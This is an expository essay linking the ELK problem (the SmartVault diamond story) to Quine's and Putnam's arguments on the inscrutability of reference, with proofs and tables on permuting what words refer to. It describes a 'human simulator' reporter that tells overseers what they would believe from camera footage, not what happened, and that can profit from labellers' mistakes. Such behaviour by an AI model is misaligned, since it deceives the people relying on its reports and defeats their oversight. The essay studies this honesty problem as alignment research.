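# Whether permuting what words refer to affects an AI reporter's answers

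## The question and the terms it needs

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the AI alignment problem of how to train an AI system to answer honestly about things it has worked out but its human overseers cannot observe. The inscrutability of reference is the thesis in the philosophy of language that no fact settles exactly which objects a speaker's words refer to. W. V. Quine argued for it, and Hilary Putnam made the reasoning behind it precise by showing that one can change which objects all the words of a language refer to at once without changing which of its sentences are true.

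The two topics are connected because an honest AI system would have to give its answers in words. If nothing settles what those words refer to, people who rely on the answers have some reason to ask whether they are relying on anything.

### The SmartVault

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, posed the problem through a story about a diamond kept in the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and actuators that can work together in ways too complicated for the owner to follow. The owner can watch the room through a camera. An AI system operates the actuators by searching over possible sequences of actions, predicting what the camera would show after each one, and carrying out a sequence whose predicted video people would judge to look good.

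The *predictor* is the trained model at the centre of this system. It takes the camera's observations so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. To predict well, it has to compute many things that never appear on video. Suppose one sequence of actions lets a thief put a screen in front of the lens, showing a film of the untouched room, and then steal the diamond. The predicted video looks perfect, so the search may well select that sequence. But a model that correctly predicts the video because of the screen must represent the screen somewhere in its internal state. Christiano and colleagues call such information latent knowledge. They grant that extra cameras would help for a while, but a strong enough planner might find ways round those too, and they want a method that works even in the worst case.

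They propose adding a *reporter*, a component that reads the predictor's internal state and answers human questions in ordinary language. The owner asks, "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" If the answer is no, the owner can reject the plan without understanding how the theft would have worked.

### Two reporters with the same training score

The obvious way to train a reporter is on questions that people can answer confidently. For example, a weak AI might operate the vault, so that any tampering is blatant and people can label the correct answers. The hope is that a reporter trained on these easy cases will also answer honestly in hard ones. Christiano and colleagues explain why it might not by describing two very different reporters that would both do perfectly in training.

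A *direct translator* answers by translating the predictor's representation of the situation into human terms. The predictor might store a value for each point in space describing what is there, while the owner thinks in broader categories such as "inside the SmartVault", "in a robber's pack" or "out of the country". The direct translator finds the diamond's coordinates in the predictor's representation and reports which category they fall under.

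A *human simulator* takes only the video and the action sequence from the predictor, works out what a person who saw them would believe, and gives that as its answer.

The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* gives an example in which the human simulator and the direct translator answer differently. Two worlds have identical camera footage, but the diamond is safe in one, while in the other someone has hacked the camera and stolen the diamond. Asked whether the diamond is still on the pedestal, the human simulator answers "yes" in both worlds because the footage is the same. The direct translator answers "yes" in the safe world and "no" in the other.

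No such pair appears in training, because training uses only cases that people understand. In those cases, what a careful person concludes from the footage is also what happened, so the two reporters give the same answers and receive the same loss, the number that training tries to reduce. If the people labelling the data make a predictable mistake, a human simulator reproduces it and receives a lower loss than a direct translator that answers correctly. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) have since proved a general result of this kind, that even perfect feedback in training cannot guarantee an honest reporter.

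The human simulator's answer about the stolen diamond is false when "diamond" has its ordinary meaning, so nothing yet involves a puzzle about reference. That puzzle would remain even if training had produced a direct translator whose honesty nobody questioned.

### Reference, extension, interpretation and truth value

Take the sentence "The spoon is in the drawer", spoken in a kitchen that contains only a spoon, a cup, a drawer and a sink. The spoon is in the drawer and the cup is in the sink.

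*Reference* is the relation between a word or phrase and the thing it stands for. "The spoon" refers to the spoon and "the drawer" refers to the drawer. For simplicity, both phrases can count as names. The words "is in" are a predicate, and they have an *extension* rather than standing for a single object. A predicate's extension is the set of things, or of ordered tuples of things, that it is true of. Since "is in" relates two things, its extension is a set of ordered pairs. In this kitchen, the set has two members, (spoon, drawer) and (cup, sink).

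An *interpretation* assigns an object to every name and an extension, which is a set of objects or ordered tuples, to every predicate. It thereby gives every sentence a *truth value*, either true or false. "The spoon is in the drawer" is true because its two names refer to the spoon and the drawer, and the pair (spoon, drawer) belongs to the extension of "is in". "The cup is in the drawer" is false because the pair (cup, drawer) does not belong to that extension.

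The same English words can also be given a perverse interpretation. Let "the spoon" refer to the cup and "the cup" refer to the spoon, and let the extension of "is in" consist of (cup, drawer) and (spoon, sink). The objects stay where they were. "The spoon is in the drawer" is still true, since "the spoon" now refers to the cup and (cup, drawer) belongs to the new extension. "The cup is in the drawer" is still false. The truth values stay the same because the change to the predicate cancels out the change to the names. But the predicate no longer means what English speakers mean by "is in", because it is now true of the cup and the drawer even though the cup is in the sink.

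Swapping the spoon with the cup is a *permutation*, a one-to-one mapping of a collection of objects onto itself. A short theorem extends the trick to any permutation of a collection of any size, and to a whole formal language. So a listener who knew only which sentences were true could not work out that "the spoon" referred to a spoon.

### What the reporter's score depends on

The SmartVault's owner and the training process are both in a similar position to that listener. Christiano and colleagues give their training procedure as pseudocode. The procedure draws an example (the earlier footage, the action taken and the later footage) from the dataset. A human asks a question that seems to have an unambiguous answer. The reporter receives the question and a sample of the predictor's internal state, then answers. The human assigns that answer a loss, which is zero for a good answer and never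 negative.

The loss therefore depends on the footage, the action, the question and the whole answer. It does not depend on what the reporter's word "diamond" refers to, and no step lets anyone mark a word's reference right or wrong. Two reporters that always give the same answers always receive the same loss.

Christiano and colleagues also consider adding penalties that do depend on a reporter's inner workings, such as the size of its parameters or the time it takes to compute an answer. One proposal penalises a reporter for reading variables that the predictor computes late, in the hope of discouraging it from relying on the finished video. These penalties could favour one reporter over another, but they measure size, speed and dependence on particular variables. A reporter could do well on all of them while what its words refer to remained as undetermined as before.

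Their standard for success also concerns answers. A trained model solves the problem if it does not give an answer that it unambiguously "knows" to be worse than some alternative. Even their test for whether a model understands a question involves only sentences. They suggest it is enough that the model can predict how people would answer more or less arbitrary hypothetical questions meant to clarify the terms.

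One of their examples suggests that this focus on sentences is sensible. Imagine an AI whose picture of the world contains only fundamental fields, constantly changing, with no lasting objects. Someone asks it, "Is this the same chair I was sitting on a minute ago?" Christiano and colleagues think the AI should say yes if nothing has happened to the chair. If someone has secretly replaced the chair with a lookalike, it would be plainly wrong to say that it is the same chair and that nothing has happened to it. The right answers are clear even though the AI's picture contains no single item for "chair" to refer to.

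Christiano and colleagues bring in reference at one point, when they give informal signs that a model knew a better answer. They require that the question be about some definite thing in the world, and that a feature of the model's computation be robustly correlated with that thing. This criterion is for people judging a proposed method and is not part of the loss. Even if it were, it is unclear whether correlation could settle reference, because a feature that varies with the diamond's position varies just as reliably with the position of the patch of space one metre above the diamond.

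### The puzzle

Suppose a reporter says "The diamond is in the vault", and on some permuted interpretation "the diamond" refers to a light bulb in the next room. Should the owner care?

There is a good case that permuted reference is harmless to anyone who asks for answers in whole sentences, though it may interest philosophers. The owner's decision whether to reject a plan depends on whether the sentence is true. If the permuted interpretation gives every sentence the same truth value as the ordinary one, the owner will never lose a diamond because of the difference. Human speech seems to be in the same position. A guard's report that the diamond is in the vault can be reinterpreted in exactly the same way, and no one has thought of this as a security weakness.

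The case for worrying is that training covers only some of the sentences. People check answers to a limited set of questions, in situations they understand, and an interpretation might match the ordinary one in all those cases but differ elsewhere. Suppose training only includes questions about whether the diamond is on the pedestal, and thefts in training always leave the pedestal bare. A reporter might then use "the diamond" for whatever glittering object is on the pedestal, and all its answers in training would be correct. If a thief later swaps the diamond for a glass replica, "The diamond is on the pedestal" would be true as the reporter uses the words but false as the owner understands them. If this counts as a case of permuted reference, the harmlessness argument fails in the novel situations people want a reporter for.

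The two sides probably don't have the same kind of reassignment in mind. In the kitchen example, the new extension of "is in" compensated for the new referents of the names. In the replica case, "is on" and "the pedestal" keep their usual interpretation, so nothing compensates for the new referent of "the diamond". The disagreement may therefore be about which reassignments preserve truth values, for which sentences and in which situations.

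Few authors have put the question in this form. Friedl and colleagues use a formal model in which every variable in the environment has a unique name and a question is one of those names, which guarantees that questions refer to the right thing. They list this among the limitations of their work and leave problems of reference for later research. *Concept Alignment* (2024) takes up a related question, drawing on Quine to ask whether an AI system's fluent English is evidence that it means what its users mean. *What Is It That You Don't Understand?* (2026) applies the inscrutability of reference to image classifiers, and describes it as unsurprising that "wolf" should designate snow for a computer vision system. That example differs from a harmless permutation, because a classifier that applied "wolf" to snow would mislabel a dog photographed in winter.

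The literature doesn't explain when permuting reference leaves an ELK reporter's answers unchanged. The closest discussion is an informal post on an online forum for alignment researchers. It treats training as a search for any interpretation of the predictor's network that makes the human teachers' answers true, and warns that many scrambled interpretations could qualify. Several of the derivations that follow are therefore original, and their only support is the reasoning given here.

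## Why permuting reference leaves every truth value unchanged

Swapping the spoon and the cup changed no truth value in the kitchen example, because the extension of "is in" changed to match the names' new referents. That example had only four objects and one predicate, but the permutation theorem covers any number of objects and predicates, and sentences of any length.

### The theorem

Call the ordinary interpretation I, and call the collection of objects under discussion its *domain*. Let p be any permutation of the domain, and write p(x) for the object to which p sends x. Two rules turn I into a new interpretation, J:

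- If a name refers to x under I, it refers to p(x) under J.
- If a predicate is true of the objects x₁, …, xₙ, in that order, under I, then it is true of p(x₁), …, p(xₙ), in that order, under J. It is true of nothing else.

The domain stays the same, so "everything" and "something" still cover the same objects. By the theorem, every sentence has the same truth value under J as under I.

*The metalinguistic perspective in mathematics* states the result with the word "plainly" in place of a proof. The proof is still worth going through because it shows which features of a permutation preserve truth values. A reassignment that lacks one of these features can change them.

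### The proof

A language with names, predicates, "not", "and" and "something" can express the other logical words. For example, "A or B" amounts to "not both not-A and not-B", and "everything is F" amounts to "it is not the case that something is not F".

The proof is by induction. It first shows that the simplest sentences keep their truth values, then that each way of building a longer sentence from shorter pieces preserves this. Every sentence is built in a finite number of such steps, so every sentence keeps its truth value.

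The simplest sentences are atomic: they apply a predicate to names, as "The diamond is in the vault" does. *The Limits of Realism* (Button 2013) gives the usual truth condition, on which an atomic sentence is true exactly when the relation its predicate picks out holds between the objects its names pick out. If the two names refer to x and y under I, and the sentence is true under I, then the pair (x, y) belongs to the predicate's extension under I. By the second rule, (p(x), p(y)) then belongs to the predicate's extension under J. By the first rule, the names refer to p(x) and p(y) under J, so the sentence is true under J.

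Conversely, if the sentence is true under J, then (p(x), p(y)) is in the new extension. Every pair in the new extension is the image of a pair in the old one, so the old extension contains some pair (u, w) with p(u) = p(x) and p(w) = p(y). Since p is one-to-one, it never sends two different objects to the same object, so u is x and w is y. The old extension therefore contains (x, y), and the sentence is true under I.

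"Is identical to" keeps the same extension, because two names refer to the same object under J exactly when they do under I.

With the connective "not", "not A" is true exactly when A is false, so if A has the same truth value under both interpretations, "not A" does too. The same reasoning works for "A and B".

The quantifiers "something" and "everything" require a more general claim. "Something is in the vault" contains the formula "x is in the vault", which isn't a complete sentence because it is true or false only once x stands for a particular object. The proof therefore has to cover formulas as well as sentences, by showing that a formula is true under I of certain objects exactly when it is true under J of the objects to which p sends them. The earlier steps still work because a variable behaves like a temporary name.

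Suppose "Something is in the vault" is true under I. Then "x is in the vault" is true of some object o under I, so it is true of p(o) under J. Conversely, suppose the formula is true of some object under J. Because p is a permutation, that object is p(o) for some o, and the formula is true of o under I. So "Something is in the vault" has the same truth value under I and J. A complete sentence has no free variables, so the theorem follows from the general claim about formulas.

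English has constructions outside this list, such as "the owner believes that", and the proof as it stands doesn't cover them.

### A vault with four objects

Imagine a much smaller SmartVault world with four objects: the diamond (d), a glass copy of it (g), the vault (v) and the street (s). Each has a name, and the only predicate is "is in".

In Situation 1 the diamond is in the vault and the copy is in the street, so the extension of "is in" is {(d, v), (g, s)}. In Situation 2 a thief has swapped them, so the extension is {(d, s), (g, v)}.

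Let p swap the diamond (d) with the glass copy (g) and the vault (v) with the street (s). On the permuted interpretation, "the diamond" refers to the glass copy and "the vault" refers to the street, so "The diamond is in the vault" is true exactly when the new extension of "is in" contains the pair (g, s). In Situation 1, p turns (d, v) into (g, s) and (g, s) into (d, v). The new extension contains (g, s), so the sentence is true. In Situation 2, p turns (d, s) into (g, v) and (g, v) into (d, s). The new extension doesn't contain (g, s), so the sentence is false. The ordinary interpretation gives the same truth value in each situation.

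In each situation, this permutation turns the two pairs into each other, so "is in" keeps its extension and only the names change reference. Most permutations also change the predicate's extension. If p swaps only the diamond and the copy, "is in" becomes true of the copy and the vault in Situation 1, although the copy is lying in the street. A stranger permutation sends the diamond to the vault, the vault to the copy, the copy to the street and the street to the diamond, so "the diamond" refers to the vault.

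| Permutation | "The diamond" and "the vault" refer to | "Is in", Situation 1 | "The diamond is in the vault" | "Is in", Situation 2 | "The diamond is in the vault" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | d and v | (d, v), (g, s) | True | (d, s), (g, v) | False |
| Swap d with g and v with s | g and s | (g, s), (d, v) | True | (g, v), (d, s) | False |
| Swap d with g only | g and v | (g, v), (d, s) | True | (g, s), (d, v) | False |
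| Cycle d → v → g → s → d | v and g | (v, g), (s, d) | True | (v, d), (s, g) | False |

Four objects have 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 permutations, including the one that leaves every object in place. The atomic step of the proof applies to each, so the sentence is true in Situation 1 and false in Situation 2 under all 24.

The object that makes a quantified sentence true can change. With ordinary reference, the diamond makes "Something is in the vault" true in Situation 1. Under the double swap, "the vault" refers to the street, and the glass copy makes the sentence true.

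If a mapping isn't one-to-one, truth values can change. Suppose a reinterpretation maps both the diamond and the copy to the diamond, and maps the vault and the street to themselves. In Situation 1, the new extension of "is in" is {(d, v), (d, s)}. "The diamond is in the street" and "The diamond is the glass copy" were both false and are now true.

### Quine's proxy functions

Quine (1992), in *Pursuit of Truth*, reaches the same result with proxy functions. A proxy function is an explicit one-to-one transformation of the objects a theory is about, where "explicit" means that anyone who can specify an object can also specify its proxy. Each predicate that was true of certain objects becomes true of their proxies instead, and the wording of the sentences doesn't change.

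Quine gives no separate rule for names because he can do without them. "Tabitha is asleep" is equivalent to "Something is asleep and is identical to Tabitha". He treats "is identical to Tabitha" as a single predicate that is true of only one thing. If a proxy function sends Tabitha to some other object, that predicate becomes true of the other object alone, just as if "Tabitha" had named it.

One proxy Quine suggests for Tabitha, a cat, is her *cosmic complement*, the whole cosmos minus the cat. Other bodies likewise receive their own complements. The mapping is one-to-one because two bodies with the same complement would be the same body. In "Tabitha is on the mat", "Tabitha" now refers to the cosmos minus Tabitha, "the mat" refers to the cosmos minus the mat, and "is on" is true of those two complements exactly when the cat is on the mat.

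Some predicates change more than one might expect. If Tabitha is smaller than the mat, then the cosmos without Tabitha is larger than the cosmos without the mat. The reinterpreted "is smaller than" must therefore be true of a larger thing and a smaller thing, in that order, so "Tabitha is smaller than the mat" remains true.

Quine offers another proxy for Tabitha, the set whose only member is Tabitha. The theorem doesn't require such sets to be in the original domain. But if they aren't, "everything" and "something" must cover the proxies and nothing else. If the domain in the vault example contained both the four original objects and their four proxy sets, "There are exactly four things" would become false.

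Quine allows that a proxy function need not always be one-to-one. For example, the logician Kurt Gödel assigned a number to each expression of a formal language. A theory that never needs to distinguish an expression from its number could give both the same proxy, even though it would be unnatural to call them identical. The owner of the SmartVault does need to distinguish the diamond from the copy, so those two could not share a proxy.

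A strengthened form of the Löwenheim–Skolem theorem gives a more drastic reinterpretation. If a theory meets certain conditions, including having a finite list of axioms, it can be reinterpreted so that all its truths are true of the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. Quine distinguishes this from his own construction, in which a proxy function maps each old object to a definite new one. The reinterpretation in numbers can't always do this, because some infinite domains have too many objects to pair off with the whole numbers. The permutation theorem doesn't depend on the Löwenheim–Skolem theorem, and it applies equally well to a domain of four objects.

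### Undetached rabbit parts

Quine's most famous example of unsettled reference comes from *Word and Object* (1960), where he imagined a linguist among speakers of an unknown language who say "gavagai" when a rabbit appears. As a one-word sentence, "gavagai" is easy to translate as "Lo, a rabbit". As a term, it might be true of rabbits or of *undetached rabbit parts*, such as ears and feet that are still attached to a rabbit. Wherever there is a rabbit there are undetached rabbit parts, and vice versa, so both readings fit the occasions when people say "gavagai". The example is not a simple permutation. The term makes up the whole sentence, and Quine points out that there is no room for compensating changes in other words and no need for them.

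Longer sentences do need such changes, including changes to the meaning of "is identical to", which a permutation never alters. A rabbit has many parts, so no one-to-one mapping can pair each rabbit with all of its parts. Suppose a field contains one rabbit, and count only its two ears and its tail as parts. "There is exactly one rabbit" means that something is a rabbit and that every rabbit is identical to it. If "rabbit" becomes true of the three parts while "is identical to" keeps its meaning, the sentence is false, because an ear is not identical to a tail.

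It becomes true again only if "is identical to" applies to any two parts of the same rabbit. Quine accepts this sort of change, and thinks translators could render the identity sign, plural endings, pronouns and other such devices in different ways. A permutation, by contrast, leaves identity unchanged.

With identity changed in this way, a version of the proof still works if the language is used to talk only about whole rabbits. Every other predicate becomes true of parts exactly when it was true of the rabbits they belong to, so "white" is true of each part of a white rabbit. The quantifier step then requires only that every rabbit has a part and every part belongs to a rabbit.

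Reinterpreting "rabbit" as true of rabbit parts is harder in a language that also has words for ears. "That ear is not a rabbit" is true in English. Under the reinterpretation, if "that ear" still refers to the ear, the sentence becomes false, and the translator has to adjust something else. Swapping each rabbit with its own left ear avoids this problem because the swap is a permutation, so the theorem applies to it directly.

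Quine also gives an example from a real language. To count five oxen in Japanese, a speaker combines a number word, an extra word called a classifier and a noun. The noun might be true of individual oxen, in which case the classifier only gives the number word its proper form. Or the noun might stand for cattle in bulk, and the classifier divides them into single animals, as "head" does in "five head of cattle". The whole phrase counts five animals on both readings. Abbott and Hauser (1995), in *Realism, model theory, and linguistic semantics*, object that evidence from the rest of Japanese shows that the classifier groups with the number word, and that this settles how the phrase gets its meaning. They may well be right about Japanese, but evidence about grammatical grouping couldn't rule out a permutation, because a permutation doesn't change the grammar of any sentence.

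### Putnam's cats and cherries

The vault example covered one sentence in two situations. Putnam wanted a stronger result that covered all the ways things could have been, which philosophers call *possible worlds*. Someone might accept that the sentences that happen to be true can't determine what "cat" refers to, but still hope that knowing which sentences would be true in each of the other possible worlds would help.

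In *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), Putnam takes the sentence "A cat is on a mat", with "is on" covering past, present and future. He defines two new predicates, "cat\*" and "mat\*", whose extensions depend on what kind of world one is in. "Is on" keeps its ordinary meaning.

| Kind of world | "Cat\*" is true of | "Mat\*" is true of | "A cat is on a mat" | "A cat\* is on a mat\*" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
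| (a) Some cat is on some mat, and some cherry is on some tree | Cherries | Trees | True | True |
| (b) Some cat is on some mat, and no cherry is on any tree | Cats | Mats | True | True |
| (c) Neither of these, so no cat is on any mat | Cherries | Quarks | False | False |

In worlds of kind (a), the starred sentence is true because a cherry is on a tree. In worlds of kind (b), the starred words apply to the same things as the ordinary ones, so the two sentences have the same truth value. In worlds of kind (c), the starred sentence is false because a cherry cannot be on a quark, a particle inside protons and neutrons. So if "cat" meant cat\* and "mat" meant mat\*, "A cat is on a mat" would keep its truth value in every possible world. The actual world is of kind (a), so "cat" would refer to cherries and "mat" to trees.

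The third row is easy to get wrong. Putnam has "cat\*" true of cherries there, but Abbott and Hauser's summary has it true of quarks. On their version, both "cat\*" and "mat\*" might be true of quarks, and the argument would then need the premise that no quark is ever on another quark. Putnam needs only the more obvious premise that no cherry is ever on a quark.

PhilPapers' *The model theoretic argument* illustrates permuting the objects of the world by suggesting that "cat" might apply to cats\*, "where cats\* might just be cherries". It is another mistake to treat this example as a permutation, because a permutation sends the cats to exactly as many objects as there are cats. There are presumably far more cherries than cats, so the new extension of "cat" could contain some of the cherries but not all of them.

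The cat\* example also preserves the truth value of only the sentence Putnam built it for. "Some cat has whiskers" is true, but if "cat" meant cat\* and "has whiskers" kept its ordinary meaning, the sentence would be false in the actual world, since cherries have no whiskers. To preserve the truth value of every sentence at once, the other predicates have to change meaning too.

### The theorem for every possible world

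Putnam proves the general result in the appendix to the same book. The proof assigns each predicate an *intension*, a rule that gives its extension in each possible world. "Creature with a heart" and "creature with kidneys" may well be true of exactly the same animals in the actual world, but they have different intensions, because there could have been an animal with one organ but not the other.

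Suppose an interpretation gives an intension to every predicate of a language. Putnam shows that there is a second interpretation that differs from the first in what the predicates are true of but makes the same sentences true in every possible world. This holds if some predicate has an extension, in at least one world, that is neither empty nor includes everything. If every predicate were true of all objects or of none, a permutation would have nothing to change. "Is a cat" meets the condition. "Is identical to" would not be enough by itself, since every permutation leaves its extension unchanged.

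For each world, the proof picks a permutation of the objects that exist there, choosing one that changes some predicate's extension if any permutation does. It then assigns each predicate the image of its old extension under that permutation. The ordinary permutation theorem guarantees that every sentence keeps its truth value in that world. The new extensions across all worlds make up the second interpretation. The permutations can differ from world to world, so the proof works even when some objects exist in only some worlds.

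Button stresses that Putnam used the argument as a *reductio*, an attempt to refute a position by showing that it leads to absurdity. Putnam was attacking a form of realism which holds that words correspond to objects in a mind-independent world, and that even a theory that is ideal by every test might be radically false. He did not conclude that people have no idea what "cat" refers to. Quine was more willing to accept the indeterminacy. Neither disputes the theorem itself, and Quine calls it "trivial and indisputable" that changes to different words can offset one another.

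In the four-object example, the appendix's method allows swapping the diamond with the copy in Situation 1 and the vault with the street in Situation 2. Each swap changes the extension of "is in". "The diamond" then refers to the glass copy in Situation 1 and to the diamond in Situation 2. "The diamond is in the vault" remains true in Situation 1 and false in Situation 2, because the names and "is in" match each other within each situation. But if the situations are moments of the same night, the owner can also ask whether the diamond has moved, and a proof that treats each situation separately does not cover that question.

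## The argument that the reporter's answers are unaffected

The reporter's answer to whether the diamond has moved is unaffected if the permutation stays the same all night. A reinterpretation is a *full permutation* if it applies one permutation to every name and every predicate, in every situation. "The diamond" might then refer to the glass copy at every moment, but "has moved" would be true of the copy exactly when the diamond has moved.

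The case for ignoring permuted reference is strongest for full permutations:

1. In training and in use, a reporter makes a difference only through its answers, that is, through which sentences it affirms and which it denies.
2. An honest reporter affirms a sentence when the predictor's picture of the situation makes the sentence true on the reporter's interpretation, and denies it when the picture makes it false.
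3. A full permutation changes no sentence's truth value in any situation.
4. So two honest reporters whose interpretations differ only by a full permutation give the same answer to every question in every situation. They are the same function from inputs to answers.
5. So they receive the same loss in training, and the owner makes the same decisions with either.

The argument depends on the premise that the reporter is honest. The permutation theorem is about truth values, and only an honest reporter's answers follow them. A human simulator is not honest, so the argument does not apply to it.

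The predictor may also assign probabilities to several possible situations. Suppose the situations in which the diamond is in the vault have a total probability of 70%. A full permutation makes "The diamond is in the vault" true in exactly those situations, so the sentence still has a probability of 70%.

Two programs can compute the same function by different steps, so a penalty on slow or large programs might still favour the ordinary reporter over the permuted one. But the two reporters may be the same network, since one set of parameters might fit both descriptions.

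### A situation absent from training

The argument doesn't rely on training data, so a situation's novelty is not by itself a reason to worry about a full permutation. Suppose again that the vault example has four objects, and that the permutation swaps the diamond (d) with the glass copy (g) and the vault (v) with the street (s). Training included only Situation 1, with the diamond in the vault, and Situation 2, with the copy there instead. Then a thief arrives with a bag (b), which was in no training example. He leaves the copy in the vault and carries the diamond into the street in the bag.

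Counting only what each thing is directly in, the ordinary extension of "is in" is {(d, b), (g, v), (b, s)}. If the permutation maps the bag to itself, the new extension is {(g, b), (d, s), (b, v)}.

| Sentence | Pair required, ordinary reference | Pair required, permuted reference | Answer on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond is in the vault | (d, v), absent | (g, s), absent | No |
| The diamond is in the bag | (d, b), present | (g, b), present | Yes |
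| The glass copy is in the vault | (g, v), present | (d, s), present | Yes |
| The bag is in the street | (b, s), present | (b, v), present | Yes |

To answer the owner's question about the diamond, the permuted reporter has to find out from the predictor whether the diamond is in the vault. It can't answer by checking on the copy, because the new extension contains (g, s) only if the old one contains (d, v). The permuted reporter therefore gets the theft right. A reporter that uses "the diamond" for whatever glitters on the pedestal doesn't check for the diamond itself, so it answers wrongly when a replica has replaced the diamond.

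Objects can also disappear. Williams (2012), in *Davidson on reference*, considers a reinterpretation on which "Asa" refers to Beth, and notes that Asa could exist in a situation where Beth does not. In the vault, the thief might melt down the glass copy, leaving "the diamond" to refer to something that is no longer there. One solution is to use a single domain containing everything that appears in any of the situations, and to treat "is present" as another predicate. The permuted "is present" is then true of the melted copy exactly when the diamond is present. "Everything" must mean "everything that is present", with "is present" permuted there too. Every sentence then keeps its truth value, although the resulting interpretation is bizarre.

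### Quine on evidence and on whole sentences

Quine reached a similar conclusion about scientific theories. He held that we test a theory by its predictions, and that a prediction is a whole sentence. In one of his examples, mineralogists find an unfamiliar pink mineral, which they name litholite, and one of them guesses its chemical composition. Together with accepted chemistry, the guess implies that litholite gives off hydrogen sulfide when heated above 180°C. They heat a piece and sniff, and if they smell nothing, they drop the guess.

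We can use a proxy function to reinterpret the whole theory so that, for each piece of litholite, the word "litholite" is true of the cosmos minus that piece. The theory still implies the same prediction, because implication depends on the form of the sentences. The mineralogists also still agree to "Hydrogen sulfide is escaping" on the same occasions, because their use of the sentence as a whole ties it to the smell. So no experiment could support one set of objects over the other. The world provides only what Quine calls "yes-or-no verdicts" on such sentences, and the SmartVault's training procedure provides little more.

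This point about evidence wouldn't reassure the owner by itself, because two theories might agree on everything anyone observes and still disagree about a diamond that no one can see. But proxy functions also preserve the truth values of sentences that nobody can check.

Quine distinguished the inscrutability of reference from *sentence-level indeterminacy*, the thesis that acceptable translations of whole sentences can conflict, even in truth value. He imagined two linguists who independently translate an unknown language. Both of their manuals fit everything the speakers do, yet each linguist would reject some of the other's translations. Changes to the words within a sentence no longer cancel out, and only changes to the translations of other sentences can compensate.

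Quine thought anyone could demonstrate the inscrutability of reference with a proxy function. He called the sentence-level thesis "serious and controversial" and had no real example of it, because nobody is likely to translate an unknown language from scratch twice. But he thought an artificial example by Levy, which uses measurement in unusual geometries, made the thesis hard to doubt.

Quine was less impressed by an example of Massey's that exchanges affirmation with negation, "and" with "or", and "everything" with "something". "Something is in the vault" might become "Everything is outside the vault", and every other sentence also conflicts with its usual translation. To fit the speakers' behaviour, the translator must also suppose that speakers are denying the sentences they volunteer. Quine considered this reversal gratuitous. An owner who adopted Massey's translations but forgot to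 reverse "yes" and "no" would misunderstand every answer.

Bostrom (1995), in *Understanding Quine's Theses of Indeterminacy*, describes a program that translates German perfectly except that it puts "It is not the case that" before every sentence. The program would be very useful to anyone who knew to delete the prefix. A full permutation is safer because the owner has nothing to delete, so she can get the right answer without knowing about the permutation.

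Bostrom finds no good argument for or against sentence-level indeterminacy, but suspects there isn't much of it. If he is wrong, the harmlessness argument does not apply, because it depends on the competing interpretations agreeing on truth values.

### Davidson on what reference is for

Donald Davidson, an American philosopher of language, came to the issue by asking how people with finite minds can understand an unlimited number of sentences. He answered with a theory of truth that has a short list of axioms. In the toy language Williams uses to explain it, one axiom is that "Asa" refers to Asa. Another is that a name followed by "runs" makes a true sentence if and only if the thing named runs. Together they imply that "Asa runs" is true if and only if Asa runs.

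With ten names and ten predicates, the language has a hundred simple sentences. A theory could give each sentence its own axiom and add two more for "not" and "and", making 102. If it instead gives each name and each predicate its own axiom, it needs only 22. Someone who learns a new name can then understand ten new sentences. When the language includes "something", a list of simple sentences isn't enough even in principle, because a predicate can be true of things that have no name.

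Reference is clearly useful here. In *Reality Without Reference* (1977), Davidson argued that it has no other use, because words refer only in the context of sentences, and sentences are what people need for their purposes. Since more than one relation between words and objects would work equally well in a theory of truth, he gave up the idea that reference is basic. He went further in *The Inscrutability of Reference* (1979), where, as Williams explains in *Permutations and Foster Problems*, he concluded that there are no grounds for taking "Londres" to refer to London rather than Sydney.

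*Davidson on reference* gives an example of a twisted theory in which "Asa" refers to Asa's best friend, and "runs" is true of anyone who is the best friend of someone who runs. "Asa runs" is then true if and only if Asa's best friend is the best friend of someone who runs. Williams says that this amounts to Asa running, provided that Asa has a best friend. The mapping from people to their best friends must also be one-to-one, a condition he states only for the general case. If Beth is the best friend of both Asa and Carl, and Carl runs but Asa doesn't, the twisted theory still makes "Asa runs" true.

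When no two people share a best friend, the twisted theory works as well as the ordinary one and has the same number of axioms. It also covers sentences nobody has used before, so a reporter that had somehow learned it would handle new combinations of familiar words correctly, without having memorised its training answers.

Williams doubts that Davidson's own principles allow theories that permute reference. An interpreter could insist that the axioms lead directly to "'Asa runs' is true if and only if Asa runs", without a step about best friends, or could prefer the simpler theory. Neither reply is decisive, because the behaviour an interpreter starts from fits both the standard and the permuted theory, and someone could make the permuted theory look simple by inventing short words for its odd notions.

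The owner doesn't need to settle this dispute. Even if simplicity or something else settles what "Asa" refers to, the truth value of "Asa runs" stays the same, so the harmlessness argument doesn't need the inscrutability of reference as a premise. Hartry Field, another philosopher of language, held in 1975 that causal relations pick out what words refer to. Even so, according to Williams, he thought that a permuted relation could explain everything that needs explaining, and he compared the choice between the causal and permuted relations to the convention of driving on the right.

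Field and Davidson both hold that reference explains events only through the truth conditions of sentences. Williams isn't sure this is correct. Physicists who posited atoms to explain heat could later use them to explain Brownian motion, the jittering of small particles in a fluid. If reference likewise turned out to explain something besides truth conditions, the premise that only answers matter would be in doubt. Two objections are attempts to find such a case, one in what the listener understands and the other in what she does.

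### Whether the listener is misled

When the reporter says "The diamond is in the vault" and its words "the diamond" refer to the light bulb in the next room, the owner still forms a belief about her diamond. She seems to have misunderstood the reporter, and to have been lucky if her belief is true.

The owner reads the words as words of her own language. George (2014) explains in *Quine's Indeterminacy* that for Quine it is trivial, within one's own language, that "rabbit" refers to rabbits, and that indeterminacy arises only in translating someone else's words. So the owner comes to believe that the diamond is in the vault, and her belief is true exactly when the sentence is true on her interpretation. The reporter affirms the sentence only if it is true on the permuted interpretation. Since the two interpretations agree on every truth value, her belief is true, and not by luck. The same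 would hold for any other sentence in any situation.

She may also believe that the reporter's word "diamond" refers to diamonds. On George's account of Quine, this means only that a successful translation pairs the reporter's word with her own, and her translation does this. A philosopher who thinks reference is a real relation between words and things could reply that she is wrong about the reporter's word. Even then, she is mistaken only about semantics and has no false beliefs about the diamond or the vault.

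The objection may appeal partly because we imagine a speaker who has the light bulb in mind. Nimtz (2005) points out that Quine's and Davidson's thesis is about what words designate, which can differ from what a speaker means to talk about. To answer correctly, the permuted reporter still has to use the predictor's information about the diamond.

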